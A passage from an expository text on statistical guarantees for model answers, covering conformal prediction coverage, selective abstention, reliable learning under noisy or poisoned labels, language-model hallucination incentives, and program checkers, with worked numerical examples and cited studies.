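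A developer normally draws the calibration data once and keeps the threshold, so an unlucky draw lowers coverage from then on. With 99 calibration examples, long-run coverage varies across draws around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points.

### Good average coverage with poor coverage for some people

More calibration data does not make coverage even. Suppose a clinic predicts outcomes for 1,000 patients, and the prediction sets contain the true outcome for 95% of 800 patients and 70% of the other 200. Overall coverage is

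0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90,

so the clinic has met its target, but patients in the smaller group have a 30% chance of getting a set that leaves out their outcome. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that coverage could even be 0% for patients under 25. If they made up 5% of the clinic's patients, coverage of 94.7% for everyone else would be enough to keep the average at 90%.

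Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain one answer and the other 400 contain several. If the true answer is in 570 of the single-answer sets and 330 of the larger sets, coverage is 90% overall, but 95% for single-answer sets and 82.5% for larger ones. In another application, the single-answer sets could be the less reliable ones, so Bob cannot assume that a set with one answer is right 90% of the time.

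The problem occurs in real data. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) used 437 steel samples to predict the stress at which steel fails after repeated loading. Split conformal intervals with a 90% target had 91.8% coverage overall but only 75.8% in the quarter of samples with the highest predicted strength, where engineers have the tightest safety margins. Every interval had the same width, which was too narrow for that quarter. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the figures are averages over 50 random splits of the same small dataset, with only about 22 test samples per quarter in each split.

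### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions

Bob would like a set that has 90% coverage for his own question. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every input without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a method satisfies

Pr( true answer in C(x) | the input is x ) ≥ 1 − α

for every x and every distribution, where C(x) is the set it returns and the probability is over the calibration data and any randomness in the answer. Take an x that has zero probability of appearing in the data, as any exact value does when inputs vary continuously. If the answer is a number, the expected length of the set at x is infinite. If there are K possible answers, the set contains at least (1 − α)K of them on average.

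To see why, suppose Bob's question has ten possible answers, and consider ten worlds that differ only in which one is correct. The calibration data don't include his question, so they are the same in every world, and the method returns each set with the same probability. But the guarantee has to hold in every world, so each of the ten answers must be in the set with probability at least 90%. The set therefore contains at least nine answers on average, however easy the question is. A method that ignored the data, and listed all ten answers nine times out of ten and none otherwise, would meet the same guarantee with sets no larger on average. For numerical answers, there is no limit on how many possibilities the set has to include.

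Written questions can recur, so their probability is not exactly zero, but this makes little difference. If a question has probability μ(x), the chance that it appears among n calibration examples is at most nμ(x). By the same argument, the average share of answers in the set is at least 1 − α − nμ(x). With α = 0.1 and 99 calibration examples, this lower bound is still 89.99% for a question that comes up once in a million.

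The theorem rules out guaranteeing good coverage on Bob's question from examples of other questions alone, though a method may still happen to have it. The theorem does not apply to a program that checks the answer directly, because that program has another source of information.

Assumptions that connect Bob's question to the others also avoid the result. In linear regression, the textbook case given by Tibshirani and colleagues, the standard prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage at every input if the answer is a linear function of the input plus normally distributed noise of constant size. A weaker assumption is that the distribution of scores changes smoothly, so that nearby inputs are informative. Fitting the other examples doesn't show that either assumption holds at Bob's question, because an exception there would not affect those examples.

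### Guarantees for groups

One compromise is to require 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without specifying which groups matter. A developer can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one group that makes up a tenth of the population, that group's error rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. In general, overall coverage of 1 − αδ gives coverage of at least 1 − α to every group with a share of at least δ.

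The resulting sets are usually much larger. Barber and colleagues proved that, when inputs vary continuously, no method with this guarantee can produce substantially smaller ones. To get smaller sets, the developer has to choose in advance which groups the guarantee will cover.

If the groups do not overlap, running split conformal prediction separately in each one gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every group, by the same proof, provided the group's examples are exchangeable. The main drawback is that this takes more data, because a finite threshold requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration examples per group, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. At 90% coverage, a group with eight examples gets a set containing every possible answer. Boruah tried this on the steel data with four groups of about 22 calibration samples each. Coverage ranged from 91.7% to 93.9% across the groups, and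 the intervals were 12% wider on average. Part of the extra width comes from rounding up k in small groups.

Boruah also tried scaling each interval by a second model's prediction of the size of the error. This raised the lowest coverage in any quarter to 87.2% without widening the intervals on average, although the method doesn't guarantee coverage in each quarter. Another adaptive method, conformalized quantile regression, first estimates the upper and lower limits from the input and then adds the same correction everywhere. It made the intervals wider in every quarter without closing the coverage gap.

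When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each sufficiently large group that contains the new input and use the highest one. This is practical only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. Suppose the groups are all neighbourhoods, each containing the inputs within some distance of a point, and there are n labelled examples. If the inputs have at least 2n + 1 numerical features, a guarantee for all large neighbourhoods of exchangeable data requires prediction sets as large as a guarantee for every large group would. A developer with 1,000 examples would reach this limit at 2,001 features, and a language model may represent a question with 4,096.

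### Thresholds that vary with the input

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed a method that replaces the single threshold with one that depends on chosen features of the input, such as its length or subject. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, restate its guarantee. Let Φ(x) be the list of features, and let f be any weighted sum of them that is never negative and is positive on average. If the new input comes from a distribution that gives each x a probability proportional to f(x) times its original probability, then

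Pr_f( true answer in C(x) ) ≥ 1 − α.

If the only feature is the constant 1, this is ordinary average coverage. If the features indicate group membership, setting f to 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives coverage for that group, even if the groups overlap. If a feature measures difficulty numerically, coverage also holds for a population in which harder questions come up more often. A guarantee for Bob's question alone would require f to be zero for every other question, which no combination of a few broad features can achieve.

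The method finds the threshold by quantile regression. For 90% coverage, it fits a function of the features to the calibration scores, with a penalty of 0.9 for each unit a score lies above the function and 0.1 for each unit a score lies below it. The best fit leaves about 90% of the scores below the function. To make the guarantee exact, the method includes the new input in the fit, tries possible scores for it, and keeps an answer if its score is no higher than the threshold fitted with that score.

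Localized methods instead give more weight to calibration examples near the new input. In a version by Hore and Barber, the program picks a random centre near the input and weights the examples by their distance from that centre, which preserves average coverage without further assumptions. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, show how close this comes to the target at a particular input. They assume that the distribution of scores changes smoothly, that every part of the input space has enough data, and some further regularity conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the gap between actual and target coverage is at most a constant times

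h^β + √( log(4/δ) / m ) + log(4/δ) / m, where m = n × p × h^d.

Here h is the radius of the neighbourhood, β measures smoothness, d is the number of features and p is the lowest density of the data. The bound holds for all inputs within distance h of the centre. A smaller h shrinks the first term because the neighbours are more similar, but it also reduces m, which measures how many neighbours there are.

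With the best choice of h, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + d)). If β = 1, halving the gap takes 16 times as much data with two features and about 4 million times as much with 20. The method is therefore most promising when a few features account for most of the variation in difficulty.

### Bounds on how many inputs have poor coverage

A developer can also limit the share of inputs with poor coverage without identifying them. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality, which earlier gave a limit on the share of inputs with high error rates, to coverage. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) For any δ between 0 and 1,

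Pr( coverage at x ≥ 1 − α/δ ) ≥ 1 − δ, over the draw of x.

With a 95% target and δ = 0.2, coverage is at least 75% on at least 80% of inputs. With δ = 0.1, it is at least 50% on at least 90% of inputs. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound on coverage is zero.

Colombo's second bound uses Cantelli's inequality and depends on V, the variance of coverage between inputs:

Pr( coverage at x ≥ 1 − α − √( V(1 − δ)/δ ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

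If V is unknown, one can use its largest possible value, α(1 − α), but the resulting bound is never better than Markov's when either is above zero. Measuring V can help. Colombo estimated values between 0.007 and 0.015 on four datasets with a 95% target. With V = 0.009 and δ = 0.1, coverage is at least 67% on 90% of inputs, compared with 50% from Markov. This is before subtracting a margin for the calibration data, which Colombo sets at 10 points in the experiments.

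These variance estimates are rough. To estimate coverage at an input, Colombo counts how many of its nearest neighbours have sets that contain the true answer, using about eight neighbours when there are 5,000 examples. With eight neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.006 even if coverage were the same at every input. This noise makes the bound looser than necessary, but averaging over neighbours can also hide real differences between them, which would make the bound too optimistic. Even with the correct V, Bob would not know whether his question is among the 10% of inputs to which the bound does not apply.

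### Conformal factuality for language models

A language model can phrase an answer in countless ways, so a developer cannot score every possible output. One solution is to sample several answers, have a second model score each one, and return those with good enough scores. The returned list is guaranteed to contain at least one correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

For each calibration question, the developer records the best score among the correct samples. The developer then sets the threshold from these scores in the same way as before. If none of the samples for a new question is correct, no threshold can help, so the model has to produce a correct answer often enough for the target to be achievable.

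Ye and colleagues use the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to let the threshold vary with signs of difficulty, such as the second model's average score for the samples. They tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on general knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). In the table, "worst group" is the lowest coverage among two groups of TriviaQA questions or five groups of GSM8K questions.

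| Method | TriviaQA, target 70%: overall | Worst group | Answers per question | GSM8K, target 95%: overall | Worst group | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scored answer only | 73.4% | 55.9% | 1.00 | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| Single threshold | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Varying threshold, no conformal correction | 69.5% | 68.7% | 0.97 | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
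| Varying threshold, shortened list | 68.4% | 62.8% | 0.88 | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Varying threshold, full list with a safety margin | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

On TriviaQA, the varying threshold raised coverage in the worst group by up to 20 points with about the same number of answers. On GSM8K, returning only the best-scored answer did almost as well in the worst group as the conformal methods, which returned two to five answers. Most of the improvement over a single threshold came from letting the threshold vary, and the conformal correction added little on these two datasets. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, however, the correction raised coverage in the worst group from 84.3% to 88.7%.

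Other details limit what a developer can expect. The TriviaQA groups came from the same features that set the threshold. With a simpler feature, the shortened list had only 45.1% coverage in the worst group, lower than with a single threshold. With an 80% target, the shortened list contained a correct answer only 76.2% of the time, presumably because shortening sometimes removed it. The safety margin accounts for an unlucky draw of the calibration data, but the guarantee is still an average over questions.

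If Bob gets a list of five answers that probably includes a correct one, he still doesn't know whether 42 is correct. Another form of conformal factuality is more useful for long answers. The developer splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, and removes the doubtful ones. The developer uses the calibration data to set the threshold for removal so that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the remaining claims are true. This probability is again an average over questions, and a strict threshold may remove most of the answer.

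### Testing for uneven coverage

The simplest test is to compare coverage between groups in new labelled data. However, looking for the worst group exaggerates the problem. If 20 groups of 50 people all have a true coverage of 90%, the lowest observed coverage will average about 82%. Conversely, groups that mix people with high and low coverage hide the difference between them.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the true answer. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better in the long run than always predicting 90%. If one does better on held-out data, coverage must be uneven.

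Their recommended measure estimates the average distance between coverage at an input and the target. For a 90% target, each test example contributes 0.1 if its set contains the true answer and −0.9 if not, and the sign flips where the classifier predicts coverage below 90%. If the classifier correctly separates the two groups in the clinic example, the 800 patients with 95% coverage contribute 760 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.9 = 40, and the 200 with 70% coverage contribute 60 × 0.9 − 140 × 0.1 = 40. The average is 80/1,000, or 8 percentage points, which is the true average distance from 90%.

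Braun and colleagues compared tests on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected coverage. They used 1,500 test examples and two kinds of prediction set, one with uneven coverage and one with exactly 90% coverage at every input.

| Test | Uneven coverage | Even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: average distance from 90% | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Groups of similar inputs: average distance from 90% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
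| Lowest coverage in any slice of the input space | 74% | 79% |

The true average distance in the uneven case was 9.8 points. The grouping test did not detect this because its groups mixed inputs with high and low coverage. The search for the worst slice flagged a problem in both cases, and it still performed poorly with 50,000 examples when coverage was even.

A low result from the classifier does not prove that coverage is even, because a weak classifier may miss unevenness and, apart from sampling error, the measure can only underestimate it. The classifier's prediction for Bob's question is also a useful estimate of coverage for that question, although it has no guarantee of its own.

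### When the inputs or answers change

Conformal guarantees fail if new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Suppose the clinic's smaller group, with 70% coverage, grows from 20% to 60% of patients. Overall coverage falls to

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80,

even though nothing about either group has changed. Bob causes a similar shift when he asks only the questions he cannot solve. A forger who searches for inputs on which the model fails can reduce coverage much further.

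Calibrating each group separately protects against a change in the groups' proportions, because coverage holds within each group. The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès extends this protection to any shift that its features can describe. If the developer knows how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed, weighting the calibration examples to match also restores average coverage. None of these corrections helps if the correct answers change for the same inputs, for example because a new treatment alters patients' outcomes.

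A developer can detect falling coverage by continuing to label some recent inputs. If a threshold based on several thousand calibration examples has a 90% target, about 180 of the next 200 sets should contain the true answer, with a standard deviation of about 4. A count of 164 would be strong evidence that something had changed. When true answers take months to arrive, as they often do in medicine, the developer can watch for changes in the inputs and in the size of the sets, but neither would change if only the true answers did.

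## Letting the model decline to answer

A prediction set gets longer when a question is hard. A model can instead give one answer when its confidence is high and decline otherwise, so Bob gets either 42 or "I don't know". This helps him only if the model tends to decline on the questions it would have got wrong.

### Setting a confidence threshold

Suppose the model attaches a confidence c(x) to its answer for each input x and answers only if c(x) is at least a threshold θ. Two figures describe the result:

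answer rate = Pr( c(x) ≥ θ )

error among answered inputs = Pr( F(x) ≠ G(x) | c(x) ≥ θ )

Both probabilities are over the draw of x from the input distribution and the model's sampling. (Papers on abstention call the answer rate "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set.) Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate. It also lowers the error among answered inputs if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong.

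If the developer knows what errors and abstentions cost, those costs determine the threshold. When a specialist charges $5 to handle a declined case and a wrong answer costs $100, the model should answer if its probability of being wrong is below 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such costs are often hard to state, for example when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. In their method the developer chooses a target error rate r, and a search looks for the lowest threshold that meets it:

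1. Take m labelled examples that played no part in training and sort them by confidence.
2. Try the threshold in the middle. Count the examples the model would answer, n, and how many of those answers are wrong, k.
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ/s, where s = ⌈log₂ m⌉ is the number of thresholds the search will try. This means solving Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/s for b, where the sum runs from j = 0 to k.
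4. If b is below r, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Repeat s times, halving the remaining range each time.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled examples, the error among answered inputs is then at most the final b. Dividing δ by s accounts for making several attempts, any of which could look good by luck.

With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 5%, the search tries ten thresholds and allows a 0.5% chance at each that the true error rate exceeds b. If the model answers 600 examples at one threshold and gets 12 (2%) wrong, b is about 4%, so a developer with a 2% target would have to raise the threshold. Even with no errors in 600 answers, b would be 0.9%, so very low targets require a lot of labelled data.

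Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on three sets of photos, with δ = 0.1%. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, CIFAR-100 has a hundred and ImageNet has a thousand.

| Target error | CIFAR-10: answer rate | Error | CIFAR-100: answer rate | Error | ImageNet: answer rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 21.3% | 1.9% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
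| 10% | not tested | not tested | 59.5% | 9.4% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 88.3% | 24.0% | 96.1% | 24.5% |

The error on new photos stayed below the target every time, but how often a model answered depended heavily on how good it was originally. The CIFAR-10 model was 93.5% accurate before it could decline to answer, and it could reach 1% error while answering 79% of the time. These are old models, and a stronger one would answer more often at the same target.

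The bound holds for any confidence score, but with a poor score the search may find no threshold that meets the target, or only one with a very low answer rate. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores at an answer rate of 60%. The error was 10% when the score was the highest probability the model gave to any category, and more than 20% when the score was based on how much the model's output varied as they switched off some of its neurons at random.

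*Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) offers another score, which a developer can add after training. It estimates how much a prediction would change if the training data had been a different sample from the same source. Retraining the model many times would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates the effect from the slope and curvature of the training loss. Uncertainty is high where few training examples resemble the input, or where the model fits the similar ones badly. The score could still miss an exception that no training example reflects.

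### An average over the answered inputs

Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound limits the average error over the inputs the model answers, and a few of those inputs can account for most of the errors. In the example of the 1,000 questions, suppose the model answers 880 of the 900 routine questions and 20 of the 100 unusual ones. On average it gets 17.6 of the routine questions and 16.4 of the unusual ones wrong, so the error among the 900 answered questions is 3.8%, down from 10%. But if Bob's question is one of the 20 unusual ones, the model is still wrong 82% of the time. By Markov's inequality, the 3.8% average implies only that at most 7.6% of the answered questions have an error rate of 50% or more.

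The share of answers that are wrong also depends on who is asking. Bob asks the 200 questions he cannot solve, and half of them are unusual. If the model answers about 98 of his 100 routine questions and 20 of the 100 unusual ones, roughly 16% of the answers he receives are wrong.

A classifier that cannot decline has to pick one of its categories even for an input that belongs to none of them, and abstention fixes this problem. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, imagines an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk, and then receives the records of someone who is nearsighted. Withholding low-confidence predictions also makes the model harder to exploit, but Papernot expects attackers to adapt to the confidence threshold.

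As with coverage, a developer can detect a rising error rate by labelling a sample of recent inputs. A falling answer rate is a warning that needs no labels, but the rate will not fall if the model is confidently wrong about the new inputs.

### Answering only where all consistent rules agree

Some methods go further and guarantee that every answer the model gives is right. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied programs that learn a yes-or-no rule from examples and can output "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call a learning method reliable if its program is never wrong when it outputs "Yes" or "No". A method whose program always outputs "I don't know" would be reliable, so they also require the method to be useful: with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples, its program must output "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of inputs.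 Unlike reliability, which holds for every input, usefulness is an average over the input distribution.

The model keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples and answers only where all of them agree. Suppose a seal holds below some unknown pressure and leaks at or above it. In tests, it held at every pressure tried up to 3.1 bar and leaked at every pressure tried from 4.0 bar up. Any cutoff above 3.1 and no higher than 4.0 fits these results. All of these cutoffs predict that the seal will hold at 2.5 bar and leak at 4.6 bar, so the model answers at both pressures. At 3.6 bar, a cutoff of 3.3 predicts a leak but a cutoff of 3.9 does not, so the model declines. The true cutoff is one of those that fit, so whenever they all agree, the answer is right.

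El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no method with the same guarantee can answer more often. Suppose another method answers "holds" at 3.6 bar. If the true cutoff were 3.5 bar, that answer would be wrong, but the tests could have given the same results, so the method cannot guarantee that its answer is correct.

Rivest and Sloan used this approach for rules that are too complicated to learn all at once, such as the US tax definition of a dependent. A teacher breaks the rule into simple parts and teaches them one at a time. When the program learns a later part, it uses only the examples on which all its candidate rules for the earlier parts agree, so it never builds on a wrong intermediate result. If the finished program is given a very unusual case, such as a taxpayer's great-great-great-granddaughter, it can output "I don't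 know".

### How often such a model can answer

The model for the seal rarely declines to answer if the m test pressures and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. It declines only if no test pressure lies between the new pressure and the true cutoff, so the new pressure must be the closest of all m + 1 to the cutoff on its side. At most two pressures can be the closest, one on each side, and each of the m + 1 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of declining is at most 2/(m + 1). With 99 tests, this bound is 2%.

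If the model learns from the result each time it sees a new pressure, it should decline on at most about 14 of the first 1,000. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) shows more generally that the number of abstentions over T random inputs grows at most in proportion to log T, whatever the distribution, if a quantity called the star number is finite. The star number is the largest number of inputs for which some rule could change its output on any one of them without changing it on the others. For a cutoff it is 2, because only the outputs for the nearest input on each side of the cutoff can change alone.

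Other kinds of rule need far more data. For a list of N possible rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

answer rate ≥ 1 − ( N ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

With 100 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the model declines on at most 0.7% of inputs. With a million rules, it needs about 69 million examples for the bound to guarantee a 99% answer rate. A model that always answers needs only about 1,700 examples to reach 99% average accuracy, because the standard bound for such models has ln N in place of N ln 2. El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that in the worst case their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

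In one example, the model never answers. The inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and each possible rule classifies inputs by which side of a straight line they fall on. Because the arcs curve, a new point always lies slightly outside the polygon formed by the training examples on its arc. Some line therefore classifies every training example correctly but puts the new point on the wrong side, so the model has to decline. If the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions instead, the answer rate approaches 100% as the amount of data grows.

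### When someone else chooses the inputs

These answer rates assume random inputs. Someone who knew the seal's cutoff could choose pressures closer and closer to it and make the model decline every time. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, therefore set a stricter standard that limits the number of abstentions even when an opponent chooses the inputs. The learner sees the correct output after each "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, all its answers in the whole run must be accurate to within a tolerance ε.

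With a finite list of N rules and no noise, a learner that keeps all the consistent rules meets this standard with at most N − 1 abstentions, because each abstention eliminates at least one rule. In an example by Li and colleagues, a fight breaks out in a bar whenever one customer, the troublemaker, is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is also there. Ten regular customers give 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the learner declines at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of customers might decline 1,024 times.

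A learner that must never be wrong can have to abstain far more often than it would err if mistakes were allowed. Suppose the correct output is "yes" only when certain conditions hold, and the learner has to find out which of n conditions matter. If it guesses "no" whenever it is unsure, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but if it may not make any, it can need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes or about a million abstentions. Noise also increases the number of abstentions. By a standard bound, estimating a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes up to 185 abstentions.

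### One bad label

All these guarantees assume that the true rule is on the list of candidates, and those for exact yes-or-no answers also assume that every label is correct. Suppose the seal's true cutoff is 3.4 bar, and a technician tests it at 3.8 bar, sees it leak and records by mistake that it held. The cutoffs that fit the records then lie between 3.8 and 4.0 bar, so the model wrongly answers "holds" everywhere from 3.4 to 3.8 bar. The data don't reveal the mistake, because many cutoffs still fit. If the technician had instead recorded a leak at 2.0 bar, no cutoff would fit all the results and the mistake would be obvious.

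Leaving the correct rule out of the candidates is just as dangerous. If the seal also leaks below 0.5 bar but nobody tested it below 1 bar, every candidate cutoff gives the same wrong prediction, that the seal will hold at 0.3 bar.

When labels contain random errors, the model can keep every rule whose error on the data is close to the lowest and answer only where those rules agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced this version in 2011, according to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025). Its guarantee is weaker because the model's answers are only guaranteed to match those of the best available rule, so they are wrong wherever that rule is wrong.

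### Corrupted data and arbitrary inputs

Balcan, Blum and colleagues address deliberate corruption of training data in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022). Their learner returns an answer with a number η. The answer is guaranteed to be right if an attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data and the true rule is in the assumed class.

Suppose the seal has 99 test results, and six of the pressures at which it held lie between 2.5 and 3.1 bar. The cutoff could be at or below 2.5 bar only if all six labels were wrong, so "holds" is the right answer at 2.5 bar as long as no more than five labels are wrong. That makes η about 5%. Only one of the results where the seal held is above 3.05 bar, so at that pressure η is zero and the answer is sure to be right only if every label is correct.

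A user who wants protection against more bad labels gets fewer answers. By the same argument as before, a model that must tolerate k bad labels declines with probability at most 2(k + 1)/(m + 1) when the data are clean. With 99 tests, raising k from 0 to 5 raises this limit from 2% to 12%.

Earlier defences against such attacks mostly certified that a limited attacker could not have changed the prediction, but the prediction could still be wrong. For example, a model that always outputs "No" never changes its answer, yet it is wrong whenever the correct answer is "Yes". *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) notes that a 2023 extension of the approach by Balcan and colleagues also covers attacks on the input.

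*Beyond Perturbations* (2020), by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, allows any test inputs, provided the training data are clean and the true rule is in the class of rules being learned. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs the whole batch of test inputs in advance, without labels. It picks a rule h that fits the training data, then searches for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but differs from it on more than a share ε of the test inputs the algorithm has not yet declined. If it finds one, it declines to answer wherever the two rules differ and searches again. When no such rule is left, it answers the remaining inputs with h.

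The true rule is always a candidate in this search. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs and the model still answered them, the search would have found the true rule and continued, as *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains. With n training examples and n test inputs, a suitable choice of ε is

ε* = √( (2d/n) log 2n ) + (1/n) log(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. With probability at least 1 − δ, wrong answers then make up at most ε* of the test inputs, and the model declines on at most ε* of ordinary ones.

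For straight lines in the plane, d is 3. With n = 100,000, δ = 5% and logarithms to base 2, ε* is about 3.3%. On the two arcs, where a model that is never allowed to be wrong cannot answer anything, Rejectron would answer nearly 97% of ordinary inputs. But it could give up to about 3,250 wrong answers in a batch of 100,000, and Bob's could be one of them. It could also decline any number of the unusual inputs.

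### Whether language models decline when they should

Nobody can be sure that a list of candidate rules for a language model includes the right one, and the model's training text contains errors. Developers therefore use confidence thresholds or train the model to write "I don't know" when its confidence is low.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common benchmarks discourage models from declining to answer. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

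The 1,000 questions show how strong the incentive is. If the model answers all of them, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If it declines to answer the 100 unusual ones, it gets 882 right and 18 wrong. Declining removes 82% of its errors but lowers its benchmark score from 90% to 88.2%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

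p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, each wrong answer costs nine points. The model that answers everything now scores 900 − 900 = 0, and the one that declines on the unusual questions scores 882 − 162 = 720.

OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the argument with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and declined on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined on 52%. On accuracy alone the older model looks slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors. But GPT-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so a user could not have relied on an answer just because the model gave one.

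Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, replied in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) that consumers would abandon a chatbot that declined to answer even 30% of their questions. He added that estimating confidence well takes extra computation, which is worth paying for in medical diagnosis but not in everyday chat. These objections are a good reason to expect slow adoption, but they do not contradict the claim that current scoring rewards guessing. A chatbot could instead give its best guess and state how likely it is to be right, which would suit users who prefer an uncertain answer to none.

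Better scoring will not be enough if models cannot tell which questions they would get wrong. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, cite research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases, and propose further training to make these judgments more accurate. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Larger models were little better at declining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most. Carefully written instructions led models to decline more often but did not solve the problem.

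## Checking or correcting a single answer with a program

If Bob asked the model to solve x² − 40x − 84 = 0, he can check the answer 42 without knowing how often the model is right or how often it declines when it should. Substituting 42 into the equation gives 1,764 − 1,680 − 84 = 0. This proves that 42 is a solution, and the proof would hold even if the model had been wrong on every other question.

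Programmers face the same problem with ordinary software. They usually test a program on inputs whose answers they already know, much like running a benchmark. They can also try to prove the whole program correct, but this takes a lot of work for large programs. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study another approach, in which a separate program, usually a much simpler one, checks each answer as it comes out. The user then doesn't have to trust the program that produced the answer. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2008) describes this approach as considering correctness one input at a time.

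The check has to match the question. If the exam asks for every solution, 42 is an incomplete answer because −2 also solves the equation, and substituting 42 will not reveal this.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan defined a program checker in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, which they presented in 1989 and published in full in 1995. Let f be a function, P a program that should compute it, and x an input. The checker receives x and can run P on x and on any other inputs it chooses. For a small probability δ, it must satisfy two conditions:

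- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − δ.

Both probabilities are over the checker's random choices, so the soundness error is at most δ for every input and every program. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be faster than any known program for f, not counting the time that P takes. Otherwise the checker could compute f(x) itself, and a programmer who had made a mistake in P might repeat it in the checker.

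Their checker for graph isomorphism uses P's answers to other questions to detect a wrong answer. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Suppose P answers that networks G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin chose G. But if they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks the same as a shuffled copy of H, so P's answer matches the coin only half the time. The chance of 20 matches in a row is then less than one in a million.

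If P answers that the networks are isomorphic, the checker runs P repeatedly to work out the relabelling one point at a time. It then applies the relabelling and compares the two networks directly.

### Certifying algorithms

In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) propose changing the program itself into a certifying algorithm, which returns a certificate w with every answer y it gives for an input x. A checker then accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is correct for x. Blum and Kannan allowed checkers to be complicated, but McConnell and colleagues want them to be so simple that programmers can be expected to get them right. They also want users to be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer.

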